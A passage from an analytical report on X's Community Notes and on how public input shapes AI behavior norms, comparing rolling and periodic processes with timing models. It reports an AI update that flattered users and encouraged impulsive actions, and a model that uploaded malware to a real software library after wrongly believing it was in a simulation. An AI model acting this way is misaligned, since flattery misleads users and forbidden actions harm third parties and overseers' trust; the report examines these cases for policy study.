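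The ten most active people have rated so many notes that removing them also removes a lot of information. Nudo and colleagues do not compare this with removing equally many ratings at random, which would show how much of the effect depends on who these people are. They also unlocked all old notes so that every status could change, whereas X normally fixes a note's status after two weeks. The experiment therefore shows that many verdicts are close calls, but not that these raters push them in the wrong direction.

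Lowering the minimum number of ratings would make this dependence worse, because one person supplies a tenth of the evidence on a note with ten ratings but only a fiftieth on a note with fifty. If very active people also tend to rate first, which the study does not test, they would supply an even larger share of the evidence behind early verdicts.

### Helpful notes that lose their status

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 13,202 of 43,782 displayed notes (30.2%) later lost helpful status and disappeared. The three researchers had used the same dataset in a 2024 preprint on reposts with colleagues. The preprint said that helpful notes tended to stay on display, although its supplement put the share that kept the status at only 70%. The data end in July 2024, before X introduced its holding period, so the share of notes that lose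 the status may be lower now.

In Slaughter and colleagues' study of posts from 2023, half of the losses of helpful status came more than 15.5 hours after the note gained it. By then many people have seen the note. In the study, 65.9% of the views of these posts came while the note was rated helpful. That is higher than the share of views that usually follows a note's appearance, so the figure probably leaves out views from before the note appeared. A note that disappears after a day may already have informed, or misled if it was wrong, most of the people it was ever going to reach.

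Notes disappeared more often from posts about health and politics, and from posts by verified accounts, older accounts and accounts with many followers. They disappeared less often from posts about science or the economy. More notes were lost from posts by left-leaning authors than from posts by right-leaning ones.

Displaying a note changes who rates it. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs tracked ratings in 15-minute steps for four hours before and after a note appeared. The number of ratings jumped by 39.3% as soon as the note appeared. The jump was 89.5% for notes that later disappeared and 17.3% for notes that lasted. People who usually rated like the note's author gave it more support after it appeared, while people who usually rated the opposite way turned against it. Both shifts were stronger for notes that later disappeared.

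When the researchers reran the scoring without ratings from people who usually disagreed with the author, the scores of the lost notes rose the most. They conclude that notes disappear mainly because of polarized or strategic rating, not because the notes are bad. In support, they report that these raters also turned against notes with high-quality sources.

The evidence is also consistent with X having displayed some of these notes too soon. Removing the ratings of people who disagree with a note's author helps notes those people dislike, whether or not their objections are fair. Bridging-based scoring is meant to find out what these people think. If few of them had seen a note before it appeared, its early score overstated its support across viewpoints, and their later ratings corrected that score. Some notes will also have crossed the threshold by chance. In the example where weak notes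 have 50% approval, 38% of them pass at 10 ratings but only 10% pass at 50, so at least 28 of every 38 that pass at 10 would fail at 50.

Fact-checking a sample of the lost notes would help separate the two explanations. If the lost notes were as accurate as the notes that lasted, factual errors could not be the reason they disappeared. The researchers did not do this check, and they say their data cannot distinguish personal bias from partisan disagreement or coordinated manipulation.

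Some coordinated manipulation clearly happens. Besides the Telegram campaign against the note on Jacqueline Kennedy, Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) reports at least twenty other occasions on which that channel or another urged subscribers to rate notes under their own posts as unhelpful. Simulations suggest that such campaigns can work with few people. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's code on 20,000 artificial notes of known quality, rated by 10,750 artificial raters, some of whom deliberately misused the system. According to Nudo and colleagues' summary, even a small minority of such raters could suppress reliable notes.

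It is unclear whether notes that reach helpful status quickly are more likely to lose it. The stability study relates disappearance to the post's topic and author, but not to how quickly the note became helpful or how many ratings it had by then. Fast notes may be less stable because they have less evidence behind them, but they also include obvious cases, which should be more stable than average. X's public data contain the ratings and status changes needed to check. A useful check would compare fast and slow notes on similar topics and with similar audiences, since a simple comparison would mix these two effects.

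### When the facts are not settled

The worked example assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so their mistakes cancel out as ratings accumulate. But in the first minutes of a news story, everyone may be looking at the same misleading evidence. A hundred raters who have seen the same incomplete election results can agree on a false note as easily as ten. In this case, extra ratings help only if people give them after better evidence arrives.

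The false rumor about Spencer Pratt's votes in the Los Angeles mayoral primary began in such a moment, though a very short one. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* identifies 60 proposed notes on 29 posts with about 25 million combined views. Of these notes, 51 correctly explained that the claim was false, and eight defended it.

X's collaborative AI tool also got it wrong at first. Its note on the original viral post confirmed that news sites had shown a batch of votes with none for Pratt, which accurately described the screenshot but not the actual count. The tool later corrected the note. The chatbot Grok also first called the result anomalous, though it said the data might be incomplete, and it clearly rejected the rumor only after corrections appeared online. At least one contributor cited Grok's support in a note defending the claim.

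A much faster verdict could have put the tool's first version under a post with millions of views. The requirement for agreement kept that version off, along with the eight notes defending the rumor. But it also kept off all 51 accurate notes, which were still not showing when DiResta downloaded the data on June 10, a week after the update. By then, county records, published logs of the count and a federal prosecutor appointed under Trump had all contradicted the claim.

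Waiting for evidence was reasonable for the first few minutes, and perhaps the first hours, until people could find the corrected figures. After that, DiResta argues, the facts were clear but the raters failed to agree. A longer delay would not have made a displayed note more accurate. X might do better with separate rules for awaiting evidence and awaiting agreement. For instance, it could ask raters to look again once official figures are out.

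### How often displayed notes are true

The best-known figure on the factual accuracy of notes comes from a 2024 audit in the medical journal *JAMA*. Allen, Desai and colleagues examined notes on COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate, according to Miller and colleagues. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs cite the audit as evidence that X's algorithm selects good notes.

The 97% accuracy rate is reassuring about the notes X displays now, but it doesn't show what would happen if X displayed more. A lower threshold would add notes that currently fall just short, and its effect on accuracy would depend on how accurate those notes are. If the number of displayed notes doubled and 85% of the added notes were accurate, the overall share of accurate notes would fall from 97% to 91%. If half of the added notes were accurate, it would fall to about 74%. If they were as accurate as the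 current ones, the overall share would stay the same, though readers would see more notes that one side rejects.

There is little evidence on which of these is closest. In DiResta's sample, 51 of 60 undisplayed notes (85%) were accurate, but they all concerned one claim that was easy to check. Contributors writing about vaccines can also cite a large body of published research, so even the 97% may not apply to breaking news.

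Raters' complaints also hint that many notes fall short of the threshold for reasons other than factual errors. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) found that when a claim seemed harder to check, raters complained more often that a note missed key points, but not more often that it was incorrect, poorly sourced or biased. The study looks only at the top note on each post, and raters can miss errors, especially on difficult subjects. Still, if these notes fail because they are incomplete, a lower threshold would show readers more incomplete notes but not necessarily more false ones.

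### Which speed-ups cost accuracy

Scoring notes more often should barely reduce accuracy. It uses the same ratings and standard, and only shortens the time between the deciding rating and the verdict. Weak notes get more chances to meet the standard by chance, but a short holding period or a stricter standard for notes with few ratings can offset this. The time saved is small, because waiting for scoring runs accounts for little of the delay.

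Sending notes to raters from the side whose ratings are missing could save more time and also improve the verdict. In the two-camp illustration, two helpful ratings from the other side were enough for a well-liked note to be shown. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the algorithm also made fewer errors when people rated notes from the other side. The people X asks may be less interested in the subject than those who find a note themselves, so their ratings could be hastier. But when a note fails because the other side finally sees it, the verdict is better and arrives sooner.

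Weighting raters by their record falls in between. It extracts more information from the same ratings, so it can speed up verdicts without making them less stable. The drawback is that some people's ratings count for more than others', based on a measure that rewards agreement with the eventual consensus.

Reaching a verdict from fewer ratings under the same rule makes it less stable, as the binomial example and the correlations from Goyal and colleagues show. It also gives each rater more influence. Lowering the threshold lets notes pass with less cross-viewpoint support, since that is what the threshold measures. It is an open question how either change would affect factual accuracy.

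None of these studies directly tests whether faster verdicts are less accurate. Researchers could test this without X showing anyone a doubtful note. They could run the published scoring code on the ratings that each old note had after one, three or six hours, once with the current threshold and once with a lower one. Fact-checkers who did not know the notes' eventual status could then check a sample of the notes that would have appeared sooner under the faster rules, or appeared only under them. The results would show how many false notes readers would see for each hour saved.

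## How public input reaches AI models today and how long it takes

A Community Note applies to one post, or to several that share an image or video. An AI behavior norm is a rule for a whole class of cases. A developer writes the rule into a specification or teaches it to the model in training.

Suppose a user complains about immigrants and later in the same conversation asks a chatbot whether the country should admit fewer of them. Under the specification that OpenAI published in October 2026, the chatbot should answer objectively. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the chatbot may take one side if the user or the developer explicitly asks, but not because it thinks the user wants to hear that side. The same applies to questions about abortion, gun control and any other disputed issue.

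The public could help set norms like this one in two ways. With rolling input, an organization collects and scores people's views continuously, as Community Notes does. With periodic elicitation, it gathers views in separate rounds, such as a yearly survey or assembly, and analyzes them after each round closes. The best-documented projects on AI norms have all used rounds.

### From a public judgment to a model's behavior

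A public judgment has to pass through six steps before it changes how a model behaves:

1. Collect views. People vote on proposed rules, or compare several answers to the same question.
2. Find agreement. The organizers decide which views have enough support, and from whom.
3. Write the rule. Someone turns votes or comments into a text that covers new cases.
4. Apply the rule. The developer can add it to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, or can train the model to follow it.
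5. Test the model. The developer checks whether the model follows the rule and whether anything else got worse.
6. Release the changed model or prompt to users.

Community Notes also collects views, finds agreement and releases the result, but it has no equivalent of the three steps in between. Raters judge the exact text that readers will see, so nobody has to write a rule afterward, train a model, or test whether the note will say what the raters approved.

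Once a change to a model's behavior is ready, a developer can release it quickly, and can also withdraw it quickly. In January 2026 OpenAI made one model's default personality more conversational by changing its system prompt, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o four days after announcing it, because the model had become too agreeable. These cases don't show how long a change takes to prepare.

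Writing a rule into a specification also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. In March 2026 OpenAI reported how consistently its models followed its specification in its own tests. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 72%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among its newest, scored 87%.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the sample as roughly representative of US adults by age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

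Polis sorts people into groups that tend to vote alike. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, explain that they then ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus". If $N_g$ people in group *g* voted on a statement and $A_g$ of them agreed with it, its score is

$$\text{consensus} = \prod_g \frac{A_g + 1}{N_g + 2}$$

The 1 and the 2 in the formula pull a group's share toward one half when few of its members have voted. Because the formula multiplies the groups' shares, a large group cannot make up for opposition in a small one. Suppose one group has 700 people and the other has 300. If 95% of the large group and 20% of the small one support a statement, it has 72.5% support overall but scores only 0.19. A statement with 70% support in both groups scores 0.49. Community Notes uses different mathematics to reward the same kind of agreement.

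The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two answers. One of these principles favors balanced information that reflects all sides, which is close to the norm in the immigration example. They then trained a model with Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, in which the model first criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to the principles. Then an AI model uses the principles to pick the better of two answers, and its choices provide the reward for further training.

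Huang and colleagues compared the publicly guided model with one trained on principles that Anthropic wrote. The publicly guided model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did about as well on language and math. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused to answer.

That model was an experiment, and little of the public constitution seems to have reached the Claude models that Anthropic sells. Anthropic's March 2024 model card for Claude 3 lists one addition to Claude's own constitution from the project, a principle on respect for disability rights.

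The exact time from input to change is unknown because the announcements of October 2023 do not give the date of the vote. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* places the start of the wider program earlier that year, so collecting the votes, writing the constitution and training the experimental model took less than ten months. Anthropic disclosed the change to Claude itself four to five months after the announcements.

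### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI published the first draft of its specification, the Model Spec, on May 8, 2024, and gave the public two weeks to comment. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI asked for views on one default in particular, "Don't try to change anyone's mind", and wanted to know how far a model should go to avoid reinforcing misinformation. In the draft's example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the ideal reply ends by saying that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs.

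OpenAI released the next version of its Model Spec on February 12, 2025, almost nine months after the comment period closed. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* credits feedback on the first version and says that pilot studies with about 1,000 people directly informed some changes.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a larger process, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is a matter of opinion. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices. Participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

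OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement by pairs of responses, guessing would give 50%. The 80% may also overstate how closely the Spec matches the participants' preferences. OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so the model could have matched the participants partly by predicting what people like.

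Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI looked for rule changes that would reduce them in two ways:

- An AI model studied the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranking closer to the participants' choices.
- A researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them.

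The researcher caught some things that the automated method missed, for example, that participants would want the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher cannot read everything if many more people take part.

This process looked for widely shared preferences but did not require agreement between people who usually disagree. Suppose 70 of 100 participants favor a change and the other 30, all from one political camp, oppose it. Adopting the change would raise average agreement with the Spec from 30% to 70%, but group-aware consensus would score it close to zero because one camp rejects it.

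OpenAI staff then adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. They considered safety policy, planned product changes and risks the participants had not been asked about, such as large-scale political persuasion. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they meant.

The revised Spec came out on September 12, 2025, 16 days after OpenAI announced the results. In the release note, OpenAI credited the process with several improvements and with clearer language in two sections. OpenAI did not publish the survey dates, so the time from input to revision is known only to be longer than 16 days. It was probably more than a month, because participants saw responses that OpenAI had generated before its work on "safe completions", a way of handling risky requests that it introduced with GPT-5 in early August. OpenAI also did not say when its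 models began to follow the new wording.

### Global Dialogues

The closest thing to a continuous process so far is the Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) Global Dialogues, a series of online discussions about the future of AI. In the first pilot, 1,200 participants from 68 countries answered forty questions in eight languages, according to CIP's *2024 Annual Report*. CIP wanted something cheap enough to repeat. It puts the cost of an in-person deliberative poll at $1–2 million and that of a global assembly at more than $10 million, and reports that the pilot cost 10 to 100 times less.

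CIP planned to hold a dialogue every month. A case study by Prolific, which recruits the participants, describes a round every two months, each with 1,000 people from more than 70 countries. Even a monthly dialogue would be periodic elicitation, because each round has its own questions and participants.

Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* states that one aim is to steer model development. Participants spend 15 to 60 minutes on a platform designed for discussion and consensus-building. Their views do not automatically become rules for a model, however much participants agree. The output is an open dataset, which developers can use or ignore.

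In 2025 CIP invited people to build things with the data, and more than 400 registered. *Democratizing AI*, an OpenAI event to announce the winners, describes the results as visualizations, benchmarks and insights. A benchmark could eventually influence a model if a developer trained or tested against it. So far, no developer appears to have credited Global Dialogues with a specific change to a model or specification, so this report cannot say how long it takes for the input to lead to a change.

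### How often the norms change

By late October 2026, OpenAI had announced six revisions of the Model Spec:

| Date | Main changes | Public input credited |
|---|---|---|
| May 8, 2024 | First draft | – |
| Feb 12, 2025 | More customization and freedom to discuss ideas | Comments on the draft, pilot studies |
| Sept 12, 2025 | Levels of authority, rules for AI agents | Collective alignment |
| Oct 27, 2025 | Users in distress, emotional reliance on AI | None |
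| Dec 18, 2025 | Principles for users under 18 | None |
| Aug 18, 2026 | Teenagers, false premises, limits of the model | None |
| Oct 29, 2026 | Reorganization around five values, less guidance on style | None reported |

OpenAI revised the Spec every five months on average, with gaps of 45 to 280 days. The table leaves out a version dated April 11, 2025, which is not in the release notes.

Public input contributed to two of the six revisions, and in both it was one influence among several. The September 2025 revision, for example, was mainly about AI agents that take actions in the world. The later revisions suggest that OpenAI changes its norms most readily in response to new products and problems with existing products. It can also change them without a public round, as it did with the rules for teenagers.

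The number of revisions only roughly measures how much the norms change. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found them similar in philosophy and practice, despite the new structure. He noticed, among other changes, that users can now override the rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, though he reports a view that this makes no practical difference.

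According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the October version. The company is exploring new training methods to close the gap.

Anthropic has revised its constitution less often but more thoroughly. The first version, from 2023, was a list of principles. Apart from the addition on disability rights, it had no major revision until January 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* describes the new version as a document of more than 10,000 words that explains the reasons behind the desired behavior and keeps rigid rules for a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic does not seem to have announced another revision since.

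Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* credits many people inside and outside the company, as well as several Claude models. But there is no sign that the new text came from a public vote like the one in 2023.

Outsiders cannot track revisions by most other developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (November 2025) found no detailed specification for the models of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. If one of these companies changed how its chatbot answers political questions, the public might notice the new answers but would have no published rule to compare them with.

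### Training on bridging-based ratings

With rolling input, developers could also skip the written rule and train a model directly on people's ratings. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, 2025) proposes a version of this called reinforcement learning from community feedback. Some of the team work on Community Notes at X, so they know the system well but also have an interest in its success.

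The proposal is to train an AI to write notes, using each note's bridging-based score as the reward, so that it learns to write notes that people with opposing views find helpful. The improved AI then writes more notes for people to rate.

The note intercept suits this purpose because it is a number, so the AI can learn even from a note that never reaches helpful status if enough people have rated it. With few ratings, the intercept stays close to zero whatever the note's quality. A developer could train a second model to predict the intercept from a note's text, which would give an instant reward for any draft, but the AI might then learn to exploit the second model's mistakes.

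Li and colleagues also warn that raters may reward notes that are polished but wrong. Training would make this worse if it rewarded persuasive writing more than accuracy.

X has built part of this system. For example, one version of Grok has had extra training on Community Notes data. That training is for writing notes, however, and no developer appears to have announced that it uses continuous bridging-based ratings to train a general-purpose chatbot.

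The method would be harder to apply to a chatbot's political answers than to notes. Many people can rate the same note because it is public, but most chatbot answers are private and each is worded differently. The developer would have to publish a sample of questions and answers for people to rate, much as OpenAI did in its survey, and keep adding new ones. The choice of questions would affect what the model learns.

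Training a chatbot on ratings would also leave no written rule for people to read. If it learned from ratings to handle immigration questions in a certain way, people could see only its answers. Alternatively, people could continuously rate proposed rules, and developers could train the model on the rules that win support across viewpoints. That would combine Anthropic's 2023 method with the rolling input of Community Notes, but someone would again have to write the rules.

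AI developers already collect one kind of continuous input, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on these ratings for the overly agreeable GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. Bridging-based scoring might not have prevented this, because people with opposing views can all enjoy flattery. Asking people to rate answers to someone else's question might work better, since they would have less reason to reward flattery aimed at another person.

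## Whether the delay would keep rules for AI behavior out of date

Developers could set norms for AI behavior through continuous public input. The record of Community Notes can support either the prediction that those norms would keep up with the models or the prediction that they would fall behind.

### The case that norms would lag

The pessimistic argument runs as follows:

1. Community Notes is the largest running case of rolling, bridging-based input, so it is the best guide to how long such input takes.
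2. It usually reaches a decision after most of the engagement with a post is over.
3. A norm for AI behavior also has to be settled before most of its use.
4. Rolling input would therefore leave AI norms out of date.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. Researchers have measured the delay on posts, and Razuvayevskaya and colleagues conclude that notes mainly correct misleading posts after the fact. The third premise and the step from posts to AI norms are inferences.

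### The case that norms would stay current

The optimistic argument compares rolling input with the processes that developers use now:

1. A rolling process can decide within hours or days.
2. Public input on AI norms currently comes in rounds, often months apart.
3. Norms go out of date over months, not hours.
4. Rolling input would therefore keep them current.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, comes closest to making this argument in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Tang presents Community Notes as a model for AI alignment, wants institutions to adjust continuously to keep pace with AI, and lists "how quickly bridging notes arrive" among the measures of success. But Tang does not compare a delay of hours with rounds held months apart, so that comparison is also an inference.

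Tang's main example is also a single round of input. In 2024 scammers in Taiwan were using AI-generated videos of famous people in advertisements. The government sent 200,000 text messages at random, and a representative group of 447 people met in groups of ten to discuss what to do. Parliament unanimously supported new laws within months, and by 2025, according to Tang, the scam ads were gone. If that account is right, asking the public periodically can be fast enough for a problem that lasts a year.

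### Whether Community Notes is a good guide

Community Notes is far larger than any exercise on AI norms. It had collected about 184 million ratings by the end of 2025, while Anthropic's public constitution drew on 38,252 votes. But Community Notes is slow partly because it has too few raters, a shortage that a process for AI norms could avoid. By October 2024, contributors had given 78.8 million ratings to 1.28 million notes, according to *Supernotes* (2024). That is an average of about 62 per note, though the typical note gets far fewer because most ratings go to popular notes.

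A developer might have only 100 open questions about its norms at any time. If 1,000 people each rated one question a day, every question would get ten ratings a day, twice the minimum a note needs before it can receive any verdict. The organizers could also assign questions to people from both camps, whereas a note depends on those people coming across it.

Finding the questions that need rules could take longer than finding misleading posts. Everyone can see a misleading post, and someone usually objects within minutes, but a chatbot's bad answer reaches one person, who may not know that others are getting the same one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus for the company. Scoring starts only after someone proposes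 a rule, so a faster scoring system would not shorten the months before that.

### How much use comes before the decision

The pessimistic argument is weakest where it treats norms like posts. A note serves one post, whose audience fades within hours. A norm applies again and again for as long as it stays in force. If people use it evenly over a period $T$ and the decision takes $d$, the share of uses that come too early is

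$$\text{share before the decision} = \frac{d}{T}$$

A delay of 18 hours is 0.2% of a year of use (18 of 8,760 hours). A post gets about 86% of its reposts in that time, assuming the 6.25-hour half-life from the earlier illustration. The delay therefore makes a correction too late for most reposts but hardly matters for a norm, and it matters even less if use grows during the year.

With yearly rounds, a question that comes up at a random time waits six months on average for the next one. Until then, the old rule applies to every use.

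OpenAI's announced revisions of its Model Spec have come five months apart on average, but the gaps are uneven. A question that comes up between revisions waits an average of 106 days, or three and a half months, for the next one. If the gaps were equal, the average wait would be two and a half months. Uneven gaps make it longer because a question is more likely to come up during a long gap than a short one. Many revisions concern something else, so the wait for one that deals with the question can be longer still.

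### When most of the use comes early

Some norms do resemble posts in that their use fades quickly. After a breaking event, many people may ask a chatbot about it for a day and then lose interest. If a norm's use halves every day, 41% of its total use comes in the first 18 hours. If it halves every week, 7% does.

A new model can also cause a problem that lasts only until the developer fixes it. OpenAI began to release its overly agreeable GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished withdrawing it around the following Tuesday. A verdict after 18 hours would have come about 15% of the way through those five days. A round of input held every two months would most likely have missed all five. Rolling input therefore misses a larger share of use when that use comes early, but periodic rounds miss even more.

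Developers can avoid some of this loss by asking for public input before people start using a model. They know when they will release it, so they could have people rate sample answers in advance. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

Events are less predictable, but existing rules can still cover them. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta lists election rumors that return every cycle with only the places and details changed, such as dead voters, destroyed ballots and suspicious machines. A norm on how a chatbot should treat incomplete vote counts could be ready long before the election, while a note can't be written until the post appears.

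### Changing the model

Agreement on a norm has no effect until the developer applies it. The fastest way to apply it is to change the system prompt. OpenAI did this late on the Sunday after the GPT-4o release to reduce the harm, and then needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier model.

New training takes longer. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company usually writes the Spec for behavior zero to three months ahead, and training may lag behind changes to the text. That range is a target rather than a measured training time, but three months is reasonable as an illustration.

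The table follows a norm for a year, starting when the question comes up. It assumes that the norm is used evenly through the year, that every question gets a verdict, and that analyzing a closed round takes no time.

| Process | Average wait for a decision | Share of the year's use under the old rule | Same share if training takes three more months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling input | 18 hours | 0.2% | 25% |
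| Monthly rounds | 15 days | 4% | 29% |
| Rounds every two months | 30 days | 8% | 33% |
| OpenAI's announced revisions | 106 days | 29% | 54% |
| Yearly rounds | 183 days | 50% | 72% |

(The last figure is below 75% because some questions would still be waiting when the year ended.)

If the norm needs new training, replacing yearly rounds with rolling input greatly reduces the share of use that falls under the old rule. Replacing monthly rounds with rolling input reduces it only from 29% to 25%, and faster scoring hardly helps. An organization with money for one improvement would do better to hold monthly rounds than to shorten a rolling process from 18 hours to nine.

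Developers can also apply a written norm without training. CIP's *Community Models* describes a system in which the model checks each question against a community's constitution, drafts an answer, evaluates the draft against the constitution and revises it before showing it to the user. A new rule can take effect as soon as someone adds it to the constitution. The extra steps take computing time on every answer, and they work only if the model interprets the rule correctly.

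A rule can be up to date and still have little effect on behavior, because no method guarantees that a model will obey it. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 wrongly convinced itself that it was on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real software library. This arguably broke one of the absolute prohibitions in Anthropic's constitution. Neerav Kingsland of the company's internal think tank acknowledged that Claude does not always follow the document.

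### Questions without a verdict

A larger gap in the optimistic argument is that it covers only questions that get settled, and most notes never do. If continuous public input on AI norms settled only a tenth of its questions, the rest would stay under the old rule however fast the scoring was.

For a resolution rate $r$, the share of a year's use that falls under a newly settled rule is

$$r \times \left(1 - \frac{d}{T}\right)$$

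If a rolling process settles 10% of its questions in 18 hours, the share of questions settled averages just under 10% over the first year after they arise. Instant scoring would add 0.02 percentage points. A yearly round that settles half of its questions averages 25% in the first year, even though questions wait six months on average, and 50% in the second. On these assumptions, yearly rounds have a higher average than the rolling process in the first year if they settle more than about 20% of their questions.

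The comparison is only fair if both processes apply the same standard. Organizers of a round can settle every question by majority vote or decide it themselves, as OpenAI's staff did after its survey. A process that requires agreement between people who usually disagree will leave more questions open. Some of those should stay open, because the old rule may be fine or no alternative may be better.

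Nobody knows whether norms would get verdicts more or less often than notes. Notes have one big advantage, since evidence can sometimes settle a factual dispute but cannot prove how much a chatbot should defer to a grieving user's religious beliefs.

Agreement on AI norms has also been hard to reach on some topics. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that experiments funded by OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program struggled with frequent shifts in public opinion and with combining views on polarizing issues. In OpenAI's 2025 survey, disagreements with the Model Spec clustered around political content, sexual content, and pseudoscience.

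People often fail to agree even on facts once those facts are politically divisive. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) describes a check by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, of 189 posts that repeated election claims it had already debunked. Only 13 of the posts had a visible note. One post that presented extended voting hours in Dallas County as proof of fraud had gone more than seven months without one. NewsGuard did not separate posts that nobody had written a note on from posts whose notes had failed to appear, so the result is better evidence of gaps in coverage than of disagreement among raters.

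There are also reasons to expect a higher rate for norms. Many notes fail because too few people rate them, and a process with fewer questions could fix that. People can also agree on how a chatbot should discuss an issue without agreeing on the issue itself. For example, supporters and opponents of immigration may both want the chatbot to present the arguments fairly. OpenAI found high agreement with its principles on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity.

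The wording of a rule also matters. In CIP's trials, Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian influencers and people returning from long prison terms all completed a constitution. But CIP found that people easily agree on ideas like "be fair" and have much more trouble saying what an AI should do. OpenAI, whose staff had almost the opposite experience, reports that consensus is often possible once people write down the tradeoffs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete.

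These findings are compatible. People who agree on "be fair" may mean different things by it, and precise wording exposes the difference so they can negotiate it. OpenAI's staff also share an employer and a deadline, so they probably compromise more readily than the public would. A rolling process could resolve a larger share of questions simply by adopting vague rules, but that would leave the hard decisions to whoever trains the model. It would be better to count a question as settled only if people from different camps also agree on how the rule applies to a set of test cases.

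### What raters say about values

Suggestions on X's collaborative notes offer a small test of how continuous input handles questions of value. De and colleagues had a language model classify about 10,500 suggestions by main purpose. It classified 21.4% as concerning program policies, including whether a note was needed, and 6.7% as value judgments.

AI revisions incorporated only 1.2% of the suggestions that were value judgments (at most about eight), compared with 37.7% of the criticisms of sources and 31.3% of the edits to wording. These figures cover the 7,004 suggestions that the researchers could check against a later version of the note.

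The result mostly shows what one AI does with comments when its task is to write a factual note. Grok rewrote the notes, and a language model then judged which suggestions the new version reflected, with instructions to answer "no" if in doubt. Bridging-based scoring did not choose among the suggestions, so the result does not show that rolling, bridging-based input filters out people's values.

The category is also a poor proxy for considered moral views because it includes insults and off-topic remarks. De and colleagues give the example "Why are you defending a pedophile?", which a good editor would also ignore.

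Whether a post needs a note is closer to a question about norms, since people have to decide when a correction is appropriate. When a new version of a note incorporated a comment on this question, its bridging-based score rose by an extra 0.086, about as much as when it incorporated a challenge to the note's claims. Under the 2022 rules, a note needed a score of 0.40 to be displayed. This is an association in a sample of only 285 revisions, and it is unclear what incorporating a comment like "Note not needed" means. Still, there is no sign here that raters from different camps reject such changes. A direct test would have the same people rate proposed norms and factual notes, and compare how often each gets a verdict.

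### The cost of a wrong norm

A bad norm affects every conversation in which it applies, whereas a bad note misleads readers of one post, or of several that share an image, and X can withdraw it. When OpenAI released the overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI found that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

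Users' early approval had misled the company. In a small trial before the release, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for excessive agreement and trusted the users' reaction. The case shows how far a mistake can spread in a few days when a developer acts on what people like at first. It was not a failure of the method proposed for norms, because the public had not voted for a norm of flattery and the ratings were not bridging-based.

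It also shows that a developer can sometimes reverse a mistake quickly. How long it is worth waiting for a better verdict depends on how long a mistake would last. Suppose that a fast verdict is wrong with probability $p$ and a slower one with probability $q$. A good new rule is better than the old one by $b$ per day, a bad one is worse by $c$ per day, and a bad rule stays in force for $L$ days before someone removes it. Waiting $W$ days then pays off only if

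$$W < \frac{(p-q)\,c\,L}{(1-p)\,b}$$

The top of the fraction is the harm that waiting prevents, and the bottom is the daily benefit that it postpones. Suppose waiting cuts the chance of error from 20% to 5%, and a bad rule does as much harm per day as a good one does good:

- If a mistake lasts 30 days, waiting is worthwhile for up to 5.6 days.
- If it lasts five days, as with GPT-4o, waiting is worthwhile for less than one day.
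- If it lasts 30 days and a bad rule does ten times as much harm, waiting is worthwhile for up to eight weeks.

The numbers are invented, but they show why one speed cannot suit every norm. A change in tone that a developer can undo overnight does not need weeks of deliberation, but a mistaken rule on how to respond to someone who may be suicidal could do irreversible harm before anyone noticed.

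### Waiting while moral views are still forming

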